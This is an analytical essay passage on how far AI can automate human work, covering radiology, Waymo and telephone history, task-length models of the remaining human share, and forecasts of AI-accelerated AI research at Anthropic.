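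Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on other work, such as supervising scans, teaching and talking to patients and colleagues. By Amdahl's law, AI that read every image instantly would let radiologists handle at most 1.6 times as many cases. Demand could absorb an increase of that size. Between 2000 and 2008, as hospitals replaced film with digital images that doctors could read faster, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%.

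Most radiology AI products in use by 2025 looked for particular conditions in particular kinds of scan. Radiology is therefore good evidence about what happens when AI takes over some of a job's tasks, but weaker evidence about the effects of a general model that could read any scan, write the report and answer the referring doctor's questions.

### Driverless cars

Driving shows how rare events can hold up automation. Almost every mile is routine, but a car will occasionally meet a flooded street, a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a lane that closed that morning. Google began its self-driving project, now the company Waymo, in 2009. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that the public would be able to use such cars within five years. In October 2020, after driving more than 20 million miles on public roads, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part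 of the Phoenix area.

A safety driver sat in the car for most of those miles. As with checking AI's work, nobody knew in advance which miles would cause trouble, so the driver had to be there for all of them and the car saved no labor. Once a car can recognize most kinds of trouble, stop safely and ask for help, the company can remove the driver from every trip at once.

Waymo limits the rare cases partly by choosing where its cars go. It maps each service area in advance and can keep cars off some roads or suspend service in bad weather. Remote staff help with the cases that remain. *Fleet response* (Waymo, 2024) explains that a car can send a question to a person, for instance when it isn't clear which lane a row of traffic cones has closed. The person looks at the camera images and answers, or suggests a route, while the car keeps control of the steering and brakes.

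Remote help saves a lot of labor if cars need it at different times. If each car needs two minutes of help in every ten hours of driving, one person could look after as many as 300 cars. But if 100 cars need help at the same moment, the last one waits more than three hours. A similar backlog occurred in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo said that so many cars had sent requests for confirmation at once that replies were delayed, and some cars held up traffic while they waited.

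By November 2026, Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet on November 11 California barred the cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

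The cars could have a low crash rate and still be banned from freeways, because the rate is averaged over millions of ordinary miles and a handful of unusual ones prompted the ban. Remote staff can help with an unusual event only if the car detects the problem. When a car classifies a closed road as open, the company or the regulator may have to exclude a whole class of roads until engineers fix the problem. Human drivers then keep all the work on those roads, including the easy miles.

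### What decides how much work remains

How much human work remains after automation often depends less on the number of hard cases than on whether people can tell them from the easy ones. Telephone companies could keep a small staff for difficult calls because callers knew when they needed an operator. Self-driving cars needed a safety driver even on easy miles because no one could reliably tell in advance which miles would be hard. Much office work is currently closer to the driving example. In the text-based work that Mertens and colleagues studied, for instance, a task's length did little to predict whether AI would fail at it.

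Demand then affects how many people the remaining work employs, and the gains and losses may fall on different occupations. Bessen found that in the US from 1980 to 2013, average computer use was associated with about 1.7% more employment growth a year in the occupations that used computers. But those occupations took work from others in the same industry, which reduced the net figure to 0.45%. Desktop publishing, for example, let graphic designers lay out pages themselves, so publishers employed more designers and fewer typesetters. A forecaster who looked only at designers would have seen the jobs gained and missed the typesetting jobs lost.

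New kinds of work are harder to predict, but they have been very important in the long run. Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller (2021), in *New Frontiers*, used eight decades of new job titles to estimate that most current employment is in tasks added since 1940. Until about 1980, new tasks appeared mainly in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. Since then they have appeared mostly in well-paid professional work and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services.

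New tasks have emerged slowly. If they grew from nothing to half of all employment between 1940 and 2018, the old tasks' share shrank by about 0.9% a year. That was fast enough while private business automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, on Jones and Tonetti's estimate, and demand for much of the old work was growing. If AI took over most of the remaining work in a year or two, firms would have to invent new tasks much faster to keep up.

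### Whether AI breaks the pattern

All these cases, except perhaps driving, involve machines that did one narrow thing. A cash machine couldn't sell a mortgage, for example. Newer AI systems can take over tasks that earlier versions left for people, so the history of narrow machines may be a poor guide. Bessen accepted in 2016 that future AI might automate entire jobs, but thought this unlikely for more than a few occupations in the near future. Even Oks, who doubts that AI will soon cause mass job losses, calls an AI system "literally a machine that can think and do things itself."

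Under the demand formula with an elasticity of 1.2, cutting the labor in each unit to 2% of its old level doubles total employment, and cutting it to 0.1% quadruples it. But cutting it to zero eliminates the jobs, however much people buy. Decades of rising employment in a heavily automated occupation are therefore not evidence that the occupation would survive the automation of its last task.

New work also offers less protection against a general technology. Women who could no longer become telephone operators found jobs as typists because no machine could yet do that work. If AI can perform a new task as soon as a firm thinks of it, the task may never employ many people. Workers would also have less time to adjust. Hand-loom weavers had decades between the spread of factory spinning and the spread of the power loom, while AI time horizons now double within months.

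But a more general machine doesn't remove every cause of delay. AT&T took decades to rebuild its business around a switch that could already do the operator's central task. AI could speed this up by writing new software or redesigning a billing system, but customers, regulators and suppliers would still have to accept the changes. Waymo's cars learn from data, yet 17 years after the project began they still can't go everywhere a human driver can. The objection is therefore strongest for work that people do entirely on computers, where mistakes are easy to correct and a firm can change its methods without new equipment or permits. It is weaker for physical work and for jobs in which a rare mistake can kill someone.

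How easily displaced workers find other jobs also depends on the size of the change. Feigenbaum and Gross note that dial telephones directly affected a small share of jobs compared with AI. A city that switched to dial lost nearly 2% of its jobs for young, white, American-born women, and other employers could absorb those who lost work. If AI took over large parts of many occupations within a few years, the employers who might have hired the displaced workers would be automating too.

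## From a success rate to a share of the economy's work

Whether displaced workers can find other jobs depends on how much of the whole economy's work AI takes over at once. Forecasts range from less than 5% of tasks in ten years to nearly all remote work by 2030. Much of the difference comes from how forecasters weight tasks and what they assume about the tasks AI can't do.

### Counting exposed tasks

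Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of AI's effect on productivity started from ratings of which tasks AI could speed up. Weighted by pay, these "exposed" tasks made up about 20% of US work. Acemoglu used an estimate from a computer vision study that automation would be profitable within ten years for 23% of exposed tasks, or 4.6% of US work. With an average cost saving of about 15% on those tasks, productivity would rise by about 0.7% over the decade. In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, published on Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak puts Acemoglu's forecast at about 0.1% of growth a year and Goldman Sachs's at about 1.5%.

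Multiplying a share of tasks by a cost saving treats the rest of the economy as unchanged. That is reasonable when AI automates 4.6% of tasks, but not when it automates half of them and people move to the other half.

Both of Acemoglu's inputs now look low. Barak notes that the price of any given level of AI ability has been falling at least tenfold a year, so many tasks that were too expensive to automate in 2024 no longer are. Exposure also depends on what counts as AI. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) estimate that tasks directly exposed to chatbots account for about 15% of US labor costs, and tasks exposed through software built on language models for another 51%. Replacing Acemoglu's 20% with the combined 66% raises the result from 4.6% of work to 15%. Acemoglu's forecast runs to 2034, so the outcome isn't known yet.

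### Counting acceptable answers

Exposure means only that AI could speed a task up. Mertens and colleagues measured whether AI produced acceptable work. They project success rates by 2030 of 88% to 97% under the lowest of their three standards, 85% to 96% for work at least as good as an average worker's, and 78% to 91% for work better than that. They describe these figures as an upper bound, because AI companies may not be able to keep increasing computing power as fast as they have.

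The study counts each example of a task once, however long it takes and however many people do that kind of work. AI did somewhat worse in fields with long tasks. In computing, for example, where the average example took 20 hours, 56% of responses were acceptable, compared with 64% in office support, where the average was three hours. Weighting each field's success rate by the hours people reported therefore lowers the overall rate, but only from 60% to about 58%.

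The work that the study left out matters much more. Bouquet and Sheffi estimate that tasks with no exposure to language models make up about 45% of US labor input. If the other 55% roughly matches the kind of work Mertens and colleagues tested, AI systems with success rates of 88% to 97% could do about half of all work. Even that estimate assumes someone gives the AI system all the information it needs, as the study's prompts did. Mertens and colleagues don't model what happens to the remaining work, though they expect many jobs to be reorganized around it.

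### Estimating how long every task takes

Another approach is to estimate the length of every task in the economy and see how many are shorter than AI's time horizon. Participants in a 2025 hackathon tried this with the tasks in O\*NET that people can do remotely. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to estimate each task's length. Beforehand, they adjusted their prompt until the model's answers roughly agreed with a hundred estimates they had made by hand. About 80% of the tasks took eight hours or less, and few took more than a week. Assuming that horizons doubled every seven months, they expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of remote tasks in 2026, more than 80% by 2028 and nearly all by 2030.

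Horizons have grown faster than that and are now about a work week, so the same method implies that AI can already do most remote tasks. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for an employee. The results differ partly because the hackathon forecast treats a task as automated once AI has a 50% chance of completing it.

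The forecast also counts every task once, however often people do it. Bouquet and Sheffi instead weight tasks by frequency, using surveys of how often workers do each of about 12,500 O\*NET tasks, from once a year to every hour. The surveys didn't ask how long the tasks take, so Bouquet and Sheffi treated each occurrence within an occupation as equally long. Under that assumption, the three most frequent tasks take about 31% of the labor in an average occupation. They acknowledge that this may give too little weight to rare tasks that take a long time.

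Calculating a task's share of working hours requires both how often it is done and how long it takes. Suppose a worker writes a 40-hour report four times a year and answers a 15-minute inquiry three times each working day, or 780 times a year. The reports take 160 hours and the inquiries 195, so the reports are 45% of the work. Counting each task once would put the reports at 50%, and counting each occurrence would put them at 0.5%. Since the frequency and length estimates both use O\*NET tasks, researchers could multiply them to get a rough distribution of working hours by task length.

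### Assuming a distribution of task lengths

Barak replaces task-by-task estimates with a simple formula in which the share of tasks longer than T is proportional to 1/T. Each doubling of the time horizon therefore halves the share of tasks that AI can't do. If horizons double every six months, the share of an industry's tasks that AI can do rises from 50% to 97% in two years. Barak calls the assumption very rough and not really justified.

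This formula counts tasks and corresponds to a count tail index of 1, at which each doubling of task length accounts for the same total hours of work. Suppose tasks range from one hour to 1,024 hours (about six months of full-time work), a range of ten doublings that each contain a tenth of the hours. When the horizon is two hours, AI can do half the tasks, but these make up only a tenth of the hours. Two years later, with a horizon of 32 hours, AI can do 97% of the tasks, which make up only half the hours.

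Barak uses a version of Amdahl's law for the remaining tasks. In the most aggressive case, the unautomated share falls fourfold a year while AI's productivity on automated tasks grows tenfold, so output would triple in the first year. Barak considers this arguably unrealistic and suggests that automating about 9% of the remaining tasks each year may be more reasonable. At that rate, people would still do 39% of the tasks after ten years, and output could be at most 2.6 times its original level.

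Epoch AI's GATE model, published in March 2025, links the share of tasks that AI can do to the computing power used to train it, rather than to time horizons. Users choose how much computing power full automation would require. People do the remaining tasks, which complement the automated ones with the elasticity of 0.61 that Tadepalli borrowed. Every task has the same weight, so GATE can't show what happens if the last tasks to be automated take most of the hours.

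### Replacing the threshold with a success curve

Except for Mertens and colleagues, these forecasters treat each task as either automated or not. The following calculation, which is an illustration and not a published forecast, uses METR's success curve instead. If h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope of the curve, the chance that AI fails at a task of length T is

1 − p = 1 / (1 + (h/T)^β).

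For tasks much shorter than the horizon, the failure rate is close to (T/h)^β. The remaining human share is the average of these failure rates, weighted by hours.

How fast that share falls depends on which task lengths account for most of the failures. In a Pareto tail, each one-doubling band of task lengths has 2^(−k) times as many hours of work as the band before it. Well below the horizon, AI's failure rate in each band is 2^β times the rate in the band before. The hours of work AI fails at therefore change by a factor of 2^(β−k) from one band to the next.

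If β is smaller than k, this factor is below 1. Most of the remaining work is then failures on ordinary, shorter tasks, and it falls as h^(−β) when the horizon grows. If β is larger than k, the failures increase with task length up to the horizon. Most of the remaining work is then in tasks about as long as the horizon or longer, and it falls as h^(−k). The smaller number sets the pace in both cases, so the remaining human share eventually falls as

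h^(−min(β, k)).

Eventually, each doubling of the horizon removes a fraction 1 − 2^(−min(β, k)) of the remaining work. Tadepalli's formula contains only k because a sharp threshold is equivalent to an infinitely steep curve.

### How steep the curve is

The slope follows from an AI system's 50% and 80% horizons:

β = ln 4 / ln(50% horizon / 80% horizon).

The table applies this to several sets of results. The last column assumes that k is larger than β.

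| Results | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope β | Remaining work a doubling eventually removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.81 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, early 2026 | 12 hours | A little over 1 hour | About 0.6 | About a third |
| OpenAI's delegated research tasks, October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 0.65 | 36% |
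| Text-based tasks, average of 41 models | About 100 hours | About 3 seconds | 0.12 | 8% |

With GPT-5's slope (β) and Tadepalli's k of 1.31, each doubling eventually removes 43% of the remaining work, compared with 60% under a sharp threshold. Reducing k to 0.9 would not change the 43%, because β would still be smaller. The tail determines this rate only if k is below about 0.8, and GDPval's task lengths suggest a k of 0.34. If task lengths are log-normal, k keeps rising with length, so β eventually determines the rate however wide the spread.

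The slopes are less certain than they look in the table. A commenter in the discussion tdo started gives GPT-5's 95% confidence intervals as 1 to 4.5 hours for the 50% horizon and 8 to 65 minutes for the 80% horizon. Using the low ends of both ranges gives a β of about 0.7, and using the high ends gives nearly 1.

The lower slope for Opus 4.6 may be partly an artifact of how METR fits the curve. To test how much a few failures on very short tasks affected the result, METR (2026) counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over two hours. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and without them β would be above 0.9.

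Errors in task lengths also flatten the curve. METR tentatively estimates that correcting for them would lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. The correction would give Opus 4.6 a β of nearly 0.8. METR also found that a single slope for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each. Fithian and Nguyen confirmed this on 11 of 12 measures. The difference between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 is therefore weak evidence that newer models have flatter curves, and 0.8 is a reasonable β for METR's tasks.

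### What people would still do

In the earlier example of a job with a one-hour median task and a spread of 1.5, the share of hours people keep depends heavily on the curve. With a sharp threshold and a 40-hour horizon, people keep only the 17% of hours in tasks longer than 40 hours. With a β of 0.8 instead, they keep 29% of hours, and about three-fifths of those are in tasks shorter than 40 hours.

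After a year of 3.6-month doublings, the horizon would be about 400 hours. People would still do 0.6% of the hours under the sharp threshold and 8% under the success curve. Almost all of that 8% would come from occasional failures on tasks shorter than the horizon, so very long tasks would by then matter much less.

The first doubling in this example removes 29% of the remaining hours, less than the 43% that each doubling eventually removes. AI still fails at so many of the long tasks that one doubling can't cut its failure rate on them by much.

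These figures describe what AI can complete, and two further adjustments bring them closer to the labor it would save. The first accounts for checking, which took reviewers 27% of the time an expert needed for the average GDPval task. The calculation assumes that people redo failed tasks from scratch and use AI only where they expect to save time. The second adjustment discounts for real work by dividing the 40-hour horizon by 18, the gap seen earlier on the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated.

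Each row below changes the starting case only as described.

| Calculation | Human share of hours now | Human share after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp threshold | 17% | 0.6% |
| Starting case: β of 0.8, spread of 1.5 | 29% | 8% |
| Flatter curve, with a β of 0.6 | 32% | 12% |
| Wider spread of task lengths, 2 instead of 1.5 | 54% | 25% |
| Checking takes 27% of each task's length | 56% | 35% |
| Horizon 18 times shorter on real work | 71% | 37% |
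| Checking and the shorter horizon together | 91% | 63% |

The discount for real work makes the largest difference today, raising the human share from 29% to 71%. Its effect shrinks if the factor stays at 18 while horizons keep doubling. After two years, the shorter horizon alone would leave people about 11% of the hours, while checking alone would still take at least 27% because a longer horizon doesn't reduce the checking. If Naam is right that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, the discount would stay important for longer.

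The spread of task lengths matters about as much as checking at first, but a spread of 2 is wider than SiP's or CESAW's task records suggest, and the effect of the spread also shrinks as horizons grow. The slope has little effect on today's share but a larger one on later shares. If the slope were as low as the 0.12 for text-based work, it would matter more than any other input after the first year or two, because each doubling would remove so little.

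### From one job to the whole economy

To extend these results to the whole economy, suppose the calculation holds for the 55% of US labor input that Bouquet and Sheffi class as exposed, and that AI can do none of the rest. In the starting case, AI could now do 71% of the exposed work, or 39% of all work. With checking and the discount for real work, it would save only 9% of the exposed labor, or about 5% of the total.

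That 5% is close to the 4.6% of tasks that Acemoglu expected firms to automate profitably by 2034, although the two measure different things. The calculation that produced the 5% gives about 20% a year later. The 5% and 20% figures assume that every employer uses AI wherever it saves time, and that slopes and task lengths from software apply to all exposed work. Employers adopt new tools more slowly than that, so AI would save less labor than these figures imply.

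## Forecasts of automated AI research

Slow adoption matters less in AI research than elsewhere, because the companies that do the research also build the tools. Their staff can use a new model before anyone outside can buy it. The work also resembles METR's tasks, so time horizons are better evidence about a research engineer's job than about most other jobs. And faster AI research produces better AI, which can speed up the research again.

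Tadepalli asks whether this loop could sustain itself in a "software-driven intelligence explosion", where progress would keep accelerating even if a company added no researchers or computing power.

### What self-sustaining acceleration requires

Ideas get harder to find as research goes on. A company can remove duplicated text from its training data only once, for example, and the next improvement takes more work. Leading laboratories have kept up partly by growing their staff about 2.4-fold a year. If hiring stopped, AI would have to expand the total research effort at least that fast to keep progress from slowing.

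AI can contribute to AI research through capability, which is the share of research tasks it can perform, and through efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. In Tadepalli's model, a self-sustaining loop needs both to improve. If only efficiency improves, an AI company gets more AI labor for the same tasks, and the tasks that still need humans limit output. If only capability improves, the same AI labor has to cover more tasks. Simpler models combine the two into one quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implication implausible.

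Write g_ν for the growth rate of efficiency, g_R for the past growth rate of research staff, and s for the share of time-horizon growth that comes from better software. The loop sustains itself if

g_ν / g_R > 1 and k·s·g_h / ((1 − σ)·g_R) > 1.

The capability condition comes from the earlier ceiling on output, L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)). The ceiling rises 1/(1 − σ) times as fast as the remaining human share, 1 − α, shrinks. That share shrinks at a rate of k·g_h, but if computing power is fixed, only the part of horizon growth due to software continues.

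Tadepalli estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, barely more than the required 2.4, so the ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07. The margin is much larger for capability, whose ceiling rises about 20-fold a year with k at 1.31 and σ at 0.61, giving a ratio of 3.45.

All the inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew each one at random from a range of plausible values, 200,000 times. Capability improved fast enough in 85% of the draws, efficiency in 56%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli cautions that the 49% is not a probability, because the ranges only span published estimates and the data describe past AI development.

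Those estimates disagree most about efficiency. The falling price of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware, implies a 3.2-fold gain each year. But researchers who retrained older model designs found a gain of only about 2.6-fold over eleven years, excluding improvements that depend on scale. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the loop sustains itself, compared with only about 2% for learning k.

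### Why the tail seems to matter so little

The 2% is surprising because k made a large difference to the earlier forecasts. One reason the figure is so low is that k affects only capability, and with the other inputs at their central values, k could fall from 1.31 to 0.38 before capability became too slow. Another is that efficiency has the lower ratio in 80% of the draws, and when efficiency is too slow, the loop fails regardless of the tail.

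The 2% also depends on the range Tadepalli chose for k, and the evidence on task lengths and project overruns allows lower values. The first row of the table shows Tadepalli's results. The other rows are new calculations that fix k at a single value and vary the remaining inputs over Tadepalli's ranges.

| Hours index k | Capability ratio at central values | Capability fast enough | Both fast enough |
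|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 to 1.87, centered on 1.31 | 3.45 | 85% of draws | 49% of draws |
| 0.74 | 1.95 | 77% | 45% |
| 0.52 | 1.4 | 52% | 31% |
| 0.34 | 0.9 | 27% | 17% |

Tadepalli's conclusion holds when a − 1 is 0.74, its value for METR's timed tasks. When a − 1 is 0.34, its value for GDPval, capability becomes the more common obstacle and the tail matters a great deal.

A gradual success curve makes less difference. With METR's slope of about 0.8, the capability ratio would still be 2.1, well above 1. The elasticity of substitution between research tasks, σ, matters more. If σ is zero, so that tasks have to stay in fixed proportions, capability needs a k of at least 0.97.

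### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers. Laboratories also need computing power to test ideas, and a training run takes the same time no matter how quickly an agent wrote the code for it. If waiting for experiments takes up a third of a project's time, doing everything else instantly can at most triple the project's speed.

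How much experiments limit research depends on how well extra labor can replace them. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two in two ways, with conflicting results. When they counted all research computing power, they got 2.58, which would make labor and experiments good substitutes. When they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models, they got −0.10 with a standard error of 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor can't replace experiments at all.

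The conflict reflects the practical question of whether an idea can be tested on a small model. If it can, researchers can think harder and run cheaper tests. Otherwise, they have to test ideas near full scale, and each test costs more as models grow.

Even a partial allowance for experiments changes Tadepalli's result. If experiments count as a research input alongside staff, past inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold. The efficiency ratio then falls from 1.07 to 0.80, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself.

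### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

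In the main published measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

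*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

Readers can't fully check these conclusions because of the redactions, which Anthropic said it made to avoid helping other developers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would be the most useful part for judging whether the remaining human work will limit progress.

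A single jump when Anthropic developed its Mythos model, with no lasting change in pace, could also explain the scores of public models alone. Mowshowitz argues that scores from unreleased models rule this out. A single jump would give forecasters little reason to expect further acceleration.

Other public measures can't settle the question. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before later training. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this loss doesn't reflect what models learn from reinforcement learning, such as how to write code and solve science problems.

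### How much research people still do

Anthropic's catalogue of 378 task categories, weighted by staff time, comes closest to measuring the remaining human share, 1 − α. Claude led 26% of that work in August, and people led the other 74%. The latter figure is only a rough guide to 1 − α, because people supervise the tasks Claude leads and Claude helps with tasks that people lead. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the measure as a way for the public to follow how far AI is building its own successors.

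The published totals allow a rough test of Tadepalli's formula. Since Claude led less than 1% of the work in February, the share that people led fell by about a quarter in six months. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would have doubled about 1.7 times in that time. Each doubling therefore removed about 16% of the remaining work, which corresponds to a k of 0.25, compared with 60% at Tadepalli's central value.

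At that k, capability would grow too slowly to sustain the loop. But the formula describes only the tail, and AI may still have been working through the shorter tasks. With a log-normal distribution, each doubling would remove more than the last. Another year of Anthropic's ratings would help show whether that is happening.

AI laboratories also compare how long their agents and employees work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. OpenAI reports 3.1 agent workdays per human workday.

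These figures measure input rather than output. If five agents attempt the same repair and one succeeds, the company records five agents' hours for one repair. If a better agent finishes in half the time, the recorded hours fall even though the output is the same. Agents can also produce more than people can use. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

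Counting lines of code has a similar weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold speedup

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra took no part in METR's assessment and saw only the redacted version.

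Models improve through both better software and more training compute. If each accounted for half of past progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software accounted for two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty in METR's estimates.

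Software research in turn needs both labor and experiments. Cotra assumes that they are equally important and have an elasticity of 1, so that progress is proportional to

√(labor × experiment compute).

With the same computing power, doubling software progress takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the labor speedup has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore puts the current labor speedup at about tenfold, but stresses that it could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

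A tenfold speedup here means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, including reading, thinking and holding meetings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this "serial labor acceleration" and considers even a fourfold speedup very unlikely for an earlier Anthropic model. Staff estimates are also weak evidence. METR (2026) gave little weight to an earlier Anthropic survey because of its small sample and its wording, and because people find such speedups hard to judge.

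The tenfold figure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's catalogue. Under Amdahl's law, doing 26% of the work instantly would make the whole only 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speedup would also require AI to cut the time people spend on the other 74% by about 86%. That is possible if AI does most of the work on tasks people still lead, but the published ratings don't show that it does.

Cotra's estimate also assumes that labor can partly replace experiments. If it couldn't, no amount of labor would have doubled progress without more computing power for experiments. So METR's result, if correct, suggests either that a shortage of computing power limits progress less than Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate implies or that Anthropic moved computing power into experiments.

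Cotra's extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the speedup compounds, with better models speeding up the research that produces still better models. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive. It requires the labor speedup to keep rising faster than ideas get harder to find.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

METR's assessment was also the largest single influence on the AI Futures Project's November forecast. Lifland and colleagues forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All of them now expect this in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The forecasters also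 give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They calculate from METR's report that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. They then estimate a date using several methods, some of which rely on research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue.

| Method | Estimated arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
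|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste along a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation ratings | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising software speedup per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Use their full model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

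The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the methods use the same data from Anthropic. The February date also comes from a model that had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November 2026, even in its most aggressive version. Keeping only the simulations that match the new figure makes the model fit the present but doesn't show that it predicts the future correctly. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a smaller, 1.2-fold speedup in May, the model's dates moved later. They looked for reasons the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

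Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, used Anthropic's ratings to project that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Extrapolating the ratings assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones, which may be wrong if effort is heavy-tailed. The record so far covers only the first quarter of the work.

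Time horizons now play a smaller part in these forecasts. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained that nobody knows which horizon would allow AI to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. They preferred to extrapolate the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers. This avoids converting a horizon into a share of work, but it depends on measuring the speedup accurately.

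### If AI picks the easy ideas first

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty describe AI research as picking apples from a tree. In their model, as Tadepalli summarizes it, AI can pick apples up to a certain height, and AI labor is plentiful. The height corresponds to capability in Tadepalli's model, but efficiency doesn't limit progress in Cunningham and Shetty's.

Suppose a laboratory has a hundred possible improvements and AI becomes able to find 30 of them. With plenty of labor, AI could find those 30 quickly. Progress would surge while it did, then depend on people finding the others or on AI becoming more capable. Something like this could produce the doubling METR measured without leading to an intelligence explosion. But if each batch of improvements makes AI capable enough to find a larger batch, the surge would continue.

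The distribution of difficulty therefore matters more in this account than in Tadepalli's simulation. When AI labor is abundant, making it cheaper adds little, and the pace depends on how much new work AI can do with each gain in capability. To tell a temporary surge from lasting acceleration, researchers would need to know whether AI's recent discoveries at Anthropic came from a backlog of ideas that people already had, which they can't determine from the public version of METR's report.

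### Choosing what to work on

A common objection to all these forecasts is that the most important part of research is choosing a direction, and nobody can score that reliably. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks in October. A laboratory can check whether an agent finished a task, but it is much harder to tell whether the task was worth doing. The little direct evidence on judgment is less favorable to AI than the evidence on coding, since METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Anthropic treats choosing research directions as one of the consequential decisions that would mark a shift from AI collaborating with people to AI leading.

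One reply is that choosing directions takes few hours, so people could keep doing it while AI does the rest. Suppose a researcher spends two hours of a 40-hour week choosing what to try. If AI speeds up the other work enough for the researcher to pursue ten times as many directions, choosing them takes 20 hours. At 20 times as many, choosing fills the whole week, so research could speed up as much as 20-fold before this task became the limit.

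Hours are a poor measure of what choosing research directions contributes. If better judgment raises the success rate of projects from one in five to two in five, it doubles the results without saving any time. And if AI chooses badly, it can waste computing power on a much larger number of experiments. If choosing directions takes 5% of the hours, weighting by hours counts it as only 5% of the work, even though it could determine the value of the rest.

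The other reply is that AI's judgment may improve, which Lifland and colleagues build into their forecast. In the typical simulation that matches METR's estimate, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. They inferred that level from what their model requires to reproduce the speedup, and did not measure it. Tadepalli's model treats superhuman judgment as a gain in efficiency, so it leaves out an explosion driven mainly by superhuman research taste.

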